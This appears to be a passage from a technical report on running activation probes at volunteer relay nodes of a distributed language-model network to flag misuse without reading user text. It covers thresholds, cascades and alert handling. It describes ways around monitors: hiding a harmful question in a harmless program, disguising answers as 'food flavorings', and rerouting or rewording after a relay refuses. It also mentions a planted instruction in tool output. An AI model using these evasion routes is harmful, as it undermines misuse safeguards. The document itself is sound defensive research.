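| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations found | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

In the headline comparison, Iris found 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi found 72.7%, but the gap would be smaller for a relay that flags whole sessions. At the 5% setting, Iris found only 1.5 percentage points more of the harmful conversations than Kimi did, and its advantage was mainly in locating the harm. At the 1% setting, which is closer to what a busy network would need, Iris was ahead on conversations too.

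Most of Iris's false alarms on passages were in conversations that contained harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless passages in those conversations, compared with 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read some of these false alarms, many of the passages appeared to be harmful, so the judge model may have mislabelled them.

These results don't show that activations are more informative than text. Iris trained on about a million labels from the same process that labelled the test set, while the text models had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same million labels. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. This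 suggests that a text classifier with 1.4 billion parameters could match a simple probe on Llama 2 70B.

A relay has no text to classify, though, so the comparison with text is only partly relevant. The more relevant result is that a small probe on one layer found 80% of harmful conversations while flagging 1% of harmless ones. This result needs checking on different traffic.

### The drop on real traffic

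Iris did much worse on deployment data than on synthetic conversations. With the thresholds fixed, the results by source were:

| Source of the test conversations | Harmful found, 1% setting | Harmless flagged, 1% setting | Harmful found, 5% setting | Harmless flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
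| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the stricter setting, Iris missed about 8% of the harmful synthetic conversations and 27% of the harmful deployment ones. It also flagged six times as many harmless conversations in the deployment data as in the synthetic data, so moving the threshold would not fix both problems. Deployment data made up more than half of the training set, so its absence from training can't explain the difference. Real conversations are apparently harder to classify, perhaps because people's purposes are less clear than a simulated attacker's assigned goal.

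A stricter test leaves whole sources out of training. Otherwise, a probe can learn features specific to one dataset, such as its typical phrasing or layout, and score well by recognising them in the test. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of Iris on synthetic conversations alone and another on a mixture of all sources, with a similar number of labelled passages. On new synthetic conversations, the two versions performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.930. On deployment and vendor conversations, the synthetic-only version scored 0.698 and the mixed version 0.836. The two other probe designs they tried lost 0.09 and 0.13 in the same test.

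This may be the most important result for relays, because a volunteer is likely to have the same training data as the synthetic-only version, with plenty of invented attacks and no examples from the network itself. The volunteer could get an excellent score on their own tests, such as 0.937, and be unable to detect the drop from it.

Some changes lowered the score much less. Training on conversations with simulated tools and testing on ones where the tools really ran lowered it by about 0.01. Training on conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1 and testing on ones from Beam, the model Iris monitors, lowered it by 0.03. An operator can therefore probably train on text from conversations with other models, provided that the activations come from the model the relay serves.

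Two public datasets give a better idea of how Iris handles outside traffic. CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, supplied 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless security requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. These are single prompts, unlike the long agent sessions in Iris's training data. Iris had the highest AUROC over the whole range of false positive rates, 0.962, but over rates below 10% it scored 0.867, while the three text models scored 0.877 to 0.893. At the 1% setting, Iris found 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 53% to 62% for the text models. It also flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while the text models flagged only one or two each.

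The other dataset, SWE-chat, contains real people's sessions with coding agents. Some sessions were as long as a million tokens, but at the 5% setting Iris flagged only 18 of the 3,217 harmless ones (0.56%), and Kimi K3 flagged one. With the same thresholds, Iris's false positive rate ranged from about 0.6% on ordinary coding to 7% on deployment data and 19% on Gray Swan's conversations, though the Gray Swan figure has a standard error of almost nine points. So an operator who doesn't know what a network's users do can't predict the rate to within a factor of ten.

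Alfano and colleagues also replayed 15,507 attempts by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to get harmful help from Beam. Of these, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. Iris flagged 1,171 of the successes before the answer began and 24 more during it, so 0.56% of all attempts would have succeeded unnoticed. Shade had no feedback from Iris when it made these attempts, and people who know about a probe and try to evade it are likely to do better.

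Other companies have built similar detectors, though less is known about their accuracy. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of a system that monitors the company's own agents for misbehaviour, not users for misuse. Alfano and colleagues list another OpenAI probe, which combines an MLP with a form of attention and is trained with one label per turn. They also cite monitors for cyber misuse that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built for Kimi K3. Goodfire's work is a closer precedent for relays because another company developed the model.

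### Gemini's results by type of traffic

Kramár and colleagues tested how their probes handled changes in traffic. They trained most of their probes on 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The ordinary harmless traffic came from one Google product for training and another for testing. They also removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts from the test set because those prompts had been built from requests in the training data.

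They set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted total of its errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classified the text. One probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search covered about 2,500 probe designs.

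| Test data | Averaged linear probe | Ten-token window | AlphaEvolve's probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
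| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |

On very long prompts, where averaging dilutes the request, the averaged linear probe missed 99% of attacks, while both of the better designs missed under 5%. On short prompts it missed 14%, compared with 9% for the ten-token window. Those short-prompt results are close enough that an operator who tested only short prompts might well prefer the averaged probe for its simplicity.

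The better designs helped less with attacks spread over several turns. The ten-token window still missed 26% of these and AlphaEvolve's probe 32%, about twice as many as the text classifier. This isn't surprising, since the training set had only 41 examples of such attacks, and more data would probably help. The ten-token window may also do worse because it is so short. The false positive rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are rough, because they are all multiples of 1/61, so there were apparently only 61 such conversations.

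The text classifier, like the probes, had weaknesses on unfamiliar traffic. Disguised attacks were hard for every detector, and the text classifier made more mistakes than any of the three probes on harmless security questions. No detector in the table was best throughout.

### Sensitive words in harmless text

A probe can also do well in testing by relying on features that merely correlate with harm. If most of the training examples that name a dangerous pathogen are harmful, the probe may learn to treat the name itself as a sign of harm and flag a vaccine researcher. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports it in probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even after harmless text on these subjects was added to the training data.

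They blame how probes combine token scores. Taking the maximum, or a weighted average that strongly favours the highest scores, lets a few words decide the result. These designs also handle long prompts best, so fixing one failure can make another worse.

He and colleagues changed the training in two ways. Their probe averages scores over every run of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages as the overall score. They also added a penalty on harmless examples when the scores of the suspicious stretches differ widely, which discourages isolated spikes. The penalty, rather than the averaging, probably keeps single words from dominating the overall score, because the runs overlap and one extreme token raises sixteen averages at once, enough to account for all eight of the highest.

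On conversations about biology, an earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.974. The new training closed about 31% of the remaining gap to a perfect score and, at a 1% false positive rate, raised recall by about 36% relative to earlier probes of this type. On more general high-stakes conversations, it improved on the same earlier probe by about one percentage point or less, as measured by a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. The method is therefore most useful in technical fields, where experts and attackers use the same vocabulary.

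Google's results show a similar pattern for cybersecurity. The probe with a ten-token window flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. Sensitive words might explain some of the difference, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same security questions when it read the text, so many of them may be hard to distinguish from harmful requests.

He and colleagues also found that probes worked better on the outputs of the attention step or the small network in each layer than on the residual stream. B can record these outputs for layers 21 to 40 as it computes them. Nodes don't send these outputs to each other, so an operator who probes only the incoming vectors can't use them. However, He and colleagues combined every layer of the model, whereas a relay could use only its own.

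### What is different at a relay

Google and Reflection could improve their probes with real traffic because they had the text and could label it. B's operator can save any number of activations but can't label them without reconstructing what users wrote. The operator therefore can't find out which attacks the probe misses or retrain it on them.

It is still possible to estimate the false positive rate. If a fraction h of requests is harmful, the share that the probe flags is:

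flagged = h × recall + (1 − h) × false positive rate

Suppose the probe flags 1% of requests and one request in a thousand is harmful. The false positive rate is then 0.90% if the probe catches every harmful request and 1.00% if it catches none. So as long as harmful requests are rare, the operator can estimate the false positive rate quite well from the share of requests flagged, without reading any of them. But that share is compatible with any recall from 0 to 100%. If it suddenly rises, the operator can't tell an attack from an influx of harmless users whose requests differ from the probe's training data.

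Public collections of real conversations are the best available substitute. He et al. took harmless examples from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and SWE-chat could supply harmless coding examples. A network could also ask users to donate conversations for training. People with something to hide presumably wouldn't donate, but the donated conversations would at least help reduce false alarms.

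Compression is a smaller problem. Petals compresses activations to one byte per number, so a probe trained on full-precision vectors would receive slightly different ones. Suppose the software rounds each number to one of 255 evenly spaced values between −a and a, where a is the largest absolute value in the group it rounds together. The typical error is about 0.0023a. If these errors are independent, a linear probe's score for one token typically shifts by about 0.0023a × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the probe's squared weights. This shift is usually small, but a few numbers in a language model's activations can be far larger than the rest. These increase a, so the smaller numbers in the same group lose much of their detail. The obvious remedy is to compress the training activations in the same way before fitting the probe, which takes almost no extra work.

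Private adapters, the small trained additions that a client can attach to the model's layers, are harder to prepare for. Only adapters in layers before B's change the vectors that B receives. Adapters on machines C and D can change which words the model writes, but not how B represents those words. When recording training data, B's operator could include B's own part of the adapter, but not the parts in layers 1 to 20.

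Some evidence suggests that probes keep working after this kind of change. He et al. fine-tuned models to work with obfuscated text, and probes trained on the original models still reached an AUROC of about 0.99. This may be because fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, as Shone and Dunlap found, so the features a probe depends on can stay in place. However, He et al.'s probes could use every layer, and a probe that works after one change may not work after others. B's operator could attach publicly available adapters to layers 1 to 20 and measure how much the probe's scores change.

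## Turning scores into alerts without reading the text

A probe gives each conversation a score, and the relay's operator sets the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones, and these false alarms matter most when harmful conversations are rare.

### A million conversations

Suppose a network handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful (the real number would differ between networks). The table applies the error rates of Iris, Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe, to this traffic.

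| Error rates used | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts per harmful conversation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% setting (94.1% recall, 5.44% false positives) | 94 | 54,000 | 579 |
| 1% setting (80.2% recall, 0.98% false positives) | 80 | 9,800 | 123 |
| 1% setting, deployment data only | 73 | 13,200 | 183 |
| 1% setting, false positive rate from ordinary coding | 80 | 900 | 12 |

The last row is much better than the others, but it combines results from two tests. The recall comes from Iris's main test set, and the false positive rate comes from SWE-chat, where Alfano and colleagues found that Iris flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions at the stricter setting. Those sessions contained no attacks, so they don't show how many attacks Iris would catch in similar traffic.

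That 0.09% comes from only three sessions out of 3,217, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.27%, or 300 to 2,700 false alerts. A small number of security professionals could add many more. Iris flagged 2% of the harmless security questions in CyberSecEval at this setting, so if one conversation in twenty were like those, these conversations alone would cause 1,000 false alerts.

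An alert still multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is about 82 at the 1% setting. This raises the chance that the conversation is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 123. That may justify a closer look, but it is far from enough to ban someone. For half of the alerts to be true at the same recall, the probe could flag only 80 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 0.008%.

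### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, an operator can score a sample of harmless conversations and see how high the scores go. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how large the sample has to be. The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. If the operator wants a false positive rate of at most α, this threshold is too low only when all m examples miss the top-scoring fraction α of harmless traffic. The probability of that is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident in the threshold, the operator therefore needs:

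m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

For a 5% false positive rate, this comes to 59 examples. A 0.1% rate requires 2,995, and a 0.008% rate requires about 37,000. The examples have to be independent and come from the same kind of traffic that the probe will monitor. Even then, the calculation guarantees nothing about recall.

Gao also tested whether probes with good AUROCs make good alarms. In one test, an AI agent built on a small open model read tool output that contained a planted instruction. A probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other monitors had thresholds set for 10% false alarms, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. The test was small and the task is quite different from detecting misuse, but it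 shows that a probe with a high AUROC can be useless as an alarm.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Alfano and colleagues avoid this problem within conversations by setting Iris's thresholds on whole conversations, but the problem returns when an operator counts alerts per user. With a false positive rate of 0.98% per conversation, a harmless user has a 39% chance of at least one alert in 50 conversations, again assuming independent errors. The errors probably aren't independent for someone who works in security, who may be flagged every week.

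A relay's operator can't read live conversations to build such a sample. But the share of conversations the probe flags is close to its false positive rate, so the operator could instead set the threshold to flag, say, 1,000 conversations per million and adjust it whenever traffic changes.

### How companies use a second reader

Google and Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms from a probe because a language model then reads the flagged text, an arrangement called a cascade.

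Kramár and colleagues combine their Gemini probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the rest to the language model to classify. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade sent on fewer than 10% of cases and still missed fewer attacks than Flash did when run on every prompt. One version had a lower overall error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs over 10,000 times less than a language model, so nearly all the remaining cost comes from running Flash on the doubtful cases.

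Passing more cases to Flash reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose because Flash's answers were replacing the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

Anthropic's cascade, Constitutional Classifiers++, protects Claude against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways around that system. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a harmless-looking program and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it looked harmless to a classifier that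 received only the output.

The researchers therefore switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, so the rate fell by about half. The new classifier cost 50% more to run, so they put a smaller language model in front of it to screen everything. That model then accounted for 77% of the total cost, because it had to read all the traffic. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening at almost no cost. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score combines the two:

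final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

Anthropic ran this version on production traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly the same share as Iris at its looser setting. The text classifier cleared roughly 99% of those alerts, so the whole system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

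The system also held up well against attack. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as a method that worked on more than five of the questions, but no method worked on all eight. But human testing is no longer the most demanding test available. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated attacker at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug-bounty participants together.

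A relay has one of the newer classifier's advantages, because the vectors it receives during an answer already reflect the question. A probe may therefore be more likely to flag a disguised answer than someone who reads only the answer. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, and a relay has no text that a second classifier could check to clear them.

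### Could a larger probe do the second check?

A second check has to be accurate on the conversations that the first probe got wrong, but it doesn't have to read the text. A larger probe might meet this requirement.

A more complex probe seems to help only a little. Alfano and colleagues tested one that compares each token with every earlier token and takes far more computation than Iris. At the stricter setting, it found 77.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 0.64% of harmless ones. In the example above, false alerts would fall from 9,800 to 6,400 and true alerts from 80 to 77. The difference in false alerts is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two rates.

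Retraining part of the language model is more promising. In their 2025 work on reusing a model's activations, Cunningham and colleagues retrained only a model's final layer to detect jailbreaks, and the retrained layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Relay B, which runs layers 21 to 40 of Llama 2 70B, doesn't have the final layer, but it could retrain a copy of layer 40, which would take up less than 2 GB, and run it only on flagged conversations. How well this works with a layer from the middle of a model is unknown.

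Because the weights are public, B's operator can also take the output of layer 40 for a flagged conversation and run layers 41 to 80 on it privately. This gives the second probe 60 of the 80 layers. Anthropic's best probe used every layer, and the second probe would come much closer to it than a probe on B's own twenty layers. The operator needs access to about 70 GB of weights, but if the first probe flags 1% of conversations, the extra computation is about 0.5% of what the whole network does. The later layers may differ slightly from the public ones if the client has modified them.

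The operator could then ask the model a yes-or-no question, as in the monitors of Oldfield and colleagues. B would lack the stored information from layers 1 to 20, so those layers would have to process the question without access to the conversation, which would be available only from layer 21 onward. It might be possible to train a monitor to work under this limitation, but nobody seems to have tried it.

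### Votes among relays

B and C could each run a probe and raise an alert only when both flag a conversation. If each probe has Iris's error rates at the 1% setting and their errors are independent, the pair would raise 64 true alerts and 96 false ones per million conversations. That would be few enough to investigate, and 40% of the alerts would be true.

The errors almost certainly won't be independent. If p is each probe's false positive rate and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, the rate at which both flag a harmless conversation is:

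p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of just 0.1 raises the number of false alerts from 96 to about 1,070. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 4,950, so the second probe removes only about half of the original 9,800.

The correlation is likely to be high, because C's vectors are B's vectors plus whatever the layers in between have added. If volunteers train both probes on the same public datasets, the probes will also learn the same labelling mistakes. A harmless request to test a company's own network for weak passwords resembles an attack at layer 40, and it probably still does at layer 60.

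Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a text classifier improved results substantially, while combining two text classifiers gave a modest gain. Two probes on the same model are more like the two text classifiers, but relay operators could reduce the overlap by using different training data and probe designs. They should also add the probes' scores instead of counting votes, since a vote treats a borderline score the same as an extreme one.

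### Explaining why a prompt was flagged

An operator who can't check whether an alert is correct may still be able to find out what caused it. The features of a sparse autoencoder make this fairly simple. The autoencoder approximates the activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + … + f(K)d(K)

Each d(k) is a fixed direction, and f(k) measures how strongly that feature is present. For most features, f(k) is zero. Researchers, or language models they use, name each feature by examining text that activates it. If a linear probe works on the features instead of on x, its score is Σ w(k)f(k) plus a constant. Feature k contributes w(k)f(k) to the score, so the operator can list the features that contribute most.

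For a flagged prompt, the list might show +2.1 for "instructions for making explosives", +1.6 for "asks the assistant to act without rules" and −0.4 for "school chemistry". A reviewer would know roughly what the conversation was about without reading it. Features can also reveal a pattern in the false alarms. If 500 alerts in one afternoon all contain a feature for security training exercises, the cause may well be a class of students. The operator could adjust the probe to ignore such cases, but then an attacker could evade detection by presenting an attack as homework.

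Features can explain the probe's decision but can't independently check it, because they come from the same vector the probe reads. They are also least useful in the hardest cases. Under the policy that Alfano and colleagues used, scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. Requests from a consultant and an attacker would both activate features for network scanning, and there may be no feature for whether the network's owner has given permission.

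Researchers disagree about whether switching from raw activations to features reduces accuracy. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* favours features when compute is limited. An interview published by Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, discusses practical cases in which features did worse, including the detection of harmful intent. An operator can avoid the question by using a probe on raw activations to raise alerts and a feature-based probe only to explain them.

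### Translating activations into text

A newer type of tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of a language model, trained together. The first copy describes an activation vector in text, and the second tries to recreate the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated vector is close to the original, so the first copy learns to include information that helps the second recreate it.

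This could serve as a second check at a relay. When a probe flags a conversation, the operator would translate the vectors at the highest-scoring tokens into descriptions, which a text classifier or a person would then check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for popular open models, so an operator might not have to train one. Running one is harder, because the part that writes the descriptions starts as a full copy of the model. For Llama 2 70B, that means about 140 GB of weights, far more than a volunteer's graphics card can hold, so the operator would have to send the flagged vectors to a larger machine.

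Accuracy is the more serious problem. The training rewards descriptions that help recreate the vector, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that they can contain false claims and depend on the layer. It recommends checking recurring themes by other means before relying on them. A relay's operator can't compare a description with the conversation, as a company can, so if a description says that the user wants to poison someone, the operator has no easy way to tell whether the tool invented this.

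Reading several tokens should help, since an invented detail is less likely to recur in all of them. But the tool might still make the same mistake throughout a conversation.

Anthropic developed the method but is cautious about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools for translating activations into text are useful and support monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The update is mainly about catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Anthropic also has the full text of what its models read and write, so it can treat translation as one source of evidence among several, while a relay would depend on it much more heavily.

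These descriptions can also reveal more than an operator needs to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions included users' traits, such as gender or occupation, when the model could infer them from context, so a reviewer checking for malware might learn that the user is a nurse.

### Getting the text after all

B's operator could also reconstruct the prompt from the activations and run the same kind of text classifier that Google and Anthropic use. With a good reconstruction, this would probably be the most accurate second check available to a relay acting alone. A few wrong words should rarely change whether a request looks like an attack.

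The operator might promise to reconstruct only flagged conversations. At Iris's stricter setting, that would be about 1% of the traffic, and more than 99% of those conversations would be harmless. Users also couldn't verify that the operator was keeping the promise.

The alert could also go to someone who already has some of the text. In the four-machine example, machine D has the answer, so B could send D its probe score and the session's identifier. D would run a text classifier on the answer and combine the two scores, much as Anthropic does. Like Anthropic's old output classifier, D's classifier wouldn't see the question, but B's score would partly make up for that. This is the closest a relay network could come to a working cascade without giving anyone text they don't already have.

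Relays could also refer alerts to the operator of a public chat website. Neither kind of referral works when users run their own Petals clients, because then nobody else has any of the text.

The user could still disclose the conversation to clear an alert. A reviewer could run the submitted text through layers 1 to 20 and compare the result with the activations that B received, which would expose a false transcript. The comparison would have to allow for small numerical differences between graphics cards, and the reviewer would need any private changes the user had made to those layers. People with something to hide would refuse, but so would many others who value their privacy. About 9,800 of the 9,880 people asked to disclose a conversation would have done nothing wrong.

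## Running the check in a live network

Relay B, which runs layers 21 to 40 of Llama 2 70B, has to fit the probe into its ordinary work. If the probe reads the output of layer 30, B would handle each request as follows:

1. Receive the prompt's vectors, labelled with the session they belong to.
2. Run its layers and copy each token's vector as it leaves layer 30.
3. Score the tokens in order, updating the probe's running state after each one.
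4. Compare the scores with the threshold.
5. Send its output to machine C, or act on the alert.
6. Do the same for each token of the answer, starting from the saved state.

The copying in step 2 is difficult because serving software joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one long table and splits long prompts into pieces, as Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains. An operator who loses track of which rows belong to which request could report one person's request as another's. Goodfire had to solve this problem to collect activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Its program copies the vectors into unused memory on the graphics card so that the model can keep running. Background threads then move them off the card and sort them by session. The system handled 14,000 tokens per second on eight cards, but it only processed existing text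 and didn't generate any.

Scoring takes very little arithmetic. A version of Reflection's Iris probe would need about 1.1 million operations per token for Llama 2 70B, and B's twenty layers need about 35 billion. The probe therefore adds about 0.003% to B's arithmetic, but the measured overhead of running a probe is much higher.

### The cost in Reflection's test

Alfano and colleagues ran Iris alongside Beam on four NVIDIA B300 graphics cards, with up to 64 simultaneous users. The users' software withheld each token until its score arrived.

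With 64 users and the probe sharing one of the four cards, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The median time to finish a response rose 18%, from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds, so users would notice the delay more than one would expect from the lost throughput.

Giving the probe a fifth card reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%. That is too small to distinguish from zero, since throughput without the probe drifted by up to 1.4% between runs. Responses still took 3.50 seconds, and output per card fell by about 20% because the same work used five cards instead of four.

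If a volunteer has only one graphics card, the computer's main processor might be able to run the probe. At 100 billion operations per second, the processor could in principle score about 90,000 tokens per second, far more than one home relay would handle. The vectors would first have to leave the graphics card, a problem that Goodfire's background copying addresses.

### Home machines and slow links

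Reflection's four cards each held a slice of every layer and exchanged results over fast connections, so the test provides no evidence about a chain of separate machines. Tong and colleagues tested Parallax over public networks, but they used data centres with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between machines. Home connections are usually slower and less regular. A volunteer's card also has less memory to spare, and its owner may want to use it for other things, such as games.

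Reflection withheld tokens from users until they were scored, but Beam could continue generating in the meantime. If relay B withholds a vector until it has a score, the whole chain stops, because the model can't start the next token until it has finished the current one. If scoring takes 5 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes about 2.5 seconds longer.

B can avoid most of this delay by sending its output on immediately and scoring the token while the other machines work. At six tokens per second, the next token's vector arrives about 170 milliseconds later, and B should have the score well before then because a slow network leaves it idle between tokens. If the score triggers an alert, B rejects the next vector. The user gets one more token than if B had waited, or a few more if the network drafts several tokens at a time.

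An operator can also save work by checking only what the user sends, which avoids scoring hundreds of answer tokens one at a time. In Reflection's replay of automated attacks, ignoring alerts raised during the answer increased the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 0.56% to 0.72%, a small loss for the work saved.

Even a small slowdown could make a relay lose much of its traffic. Parallax machines publish their speed every second or two, and the scheduler sends each request along the fastest path. A relay that is 5% slower than an otherwise identical neighbour would get requests mainly when the neighbour is busy. Petals clients also choose servers by estimated speed, so relays that screen may receive a smaller share of requests than their share of the network.

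### When a conversation moves to another node

Volunteers turn their computers off, so a conversation may begin on one relay and continue on another. The new relay needs the key-value cache and the probe's running state.

Iris keeps the probe's running state as 128 numbers per conversation, which take up 512 bytes at four bytes each, so B could easily back it up after every token. By comparison, B's key-value cache for a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer is about 120 MB. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describes copying such caches between machines as difficult because they take up scarce graphics memory and are short-lived.

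Petals needs no handover when a server disappears, because Borzunov and colleagues designed the client to keep a copy of everything it has sent to each stage of the chain. The client finds another server with the same layers and sends it the stored vectors, which the new server uses to rebuild the cache. For 1,499 vectors this is about 25 MB, which takes two seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. The new server can run its own probe over the same vectors and reach nearly the same state as the old server's probe. A user might edit the stored vectors to hide an earlier request, but the new server also builds the cache from them, so careless edits would spoil the answer.

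This works only if the new server has a probe for one of its own layers, which may not include layer 30.

Caching between turns is more awkward. Many systems keep the cache from a user's last message to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation. *Superfluid* (2026), in which each machine runs a complete model, sends the next message first to the machine with the longest matching cache. It also logs token IDs so that another machine can rebuild a lost cache.

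A relay has no such log. If it reuses a cache and processes only the new message, a probe that starts from zero misses everything before that message. In Reflection's example of a destructive job described as "billing offboarding", the probe would lose its own record of how the job began, although the model's activations would still carry some of that context. The relay should therefore save the probe's state with the cache.

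If another relay takes over without receiving the earlier vectors, it needs:

- the 128 numbers and any alert already raised
- the session identifier and the number of tokens processed so far
- the exact version of the probe and the layer it reads

The probe version matters because a probe with different weights can't use the 128 numbers. If this record passes through the user's client, B also has to sign it, because the user could otherwise replace it with the state from a harmless conversation.

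### What to do with an alert

An alert may come too late to prevent the first harmful step. At Iris's looser setting, the first alert came before the first harmful passage in 10% of harmful test conversations, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alert. The relay's response to an alert also has to allow for false alarms, which would greatly outnumber true alerts if harmful conversations are rare.

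B's most direct response is to stop processing the request. In Petals this achieves little, because the client treats a refusal like any other failure. The client bans the server, finds a replacement and replays the conversation. Someone with a harmful request learns which server to avoid and, unless the replacement also screens requests, loses only a few seconds. They can also use refusals to test different wordings until one gets through.

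If few relays screen requests, a false alert delays a harmless user by a few seconds. If all relays run the same probe, a false alert could lock out a security engineer, who would have nobody to appeal to because no relay has the text of the request. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a job could also leave files partly changed.

B could log the alert and let the request continue. Over time, the log could reveal an address that causes alerts every day. Petals servers normally send their output to the client as well as to the next server, so B would usually have a network address to record. A false alert would harm the user later, if the log leaked or a court demanded it. Most entries would probably concern people who had done nothing wrong. Keeping only a count for each address and deleting the count after a month would reduce the damage.

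Relays can send their alerts to a coordinator, which can combine them when each relay handles only part of a user's traffic. Petals has no central coordinator that admits or expels users, but some other networks have one. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a scheduler sends the user's tokens to the first machine and receives each token of the answer. The scheduler could run a text classifier on all of this text, so alerts from relays would add little. A coordinator without the text has only the relays' scores, and if it bans users based on those, a false alert cuts that user off from the whole network instead of one relay.

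The coordinator might not know whom to ban after an alert. *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that passes each request through other users' computers to hide who sent it. An alert in such a network could stop a request but couldn't easily be linked to a person.

Referring the alert to the client's operator does the least harm when that operator is a public chat website. The website already has the text, so a false alert only leads to one extra check, and nobody new reads the conversation. But when users run their own clients, a referral just warns the person under suspicion.

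B could also change the answer. Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking by altering its activations as it generated text, and a relay could use the same method to push a model towards refusing. This seems like a bad idea, because a harmless user would get a worse answer without knowing why, and B would no longer be computing its layers correctly.

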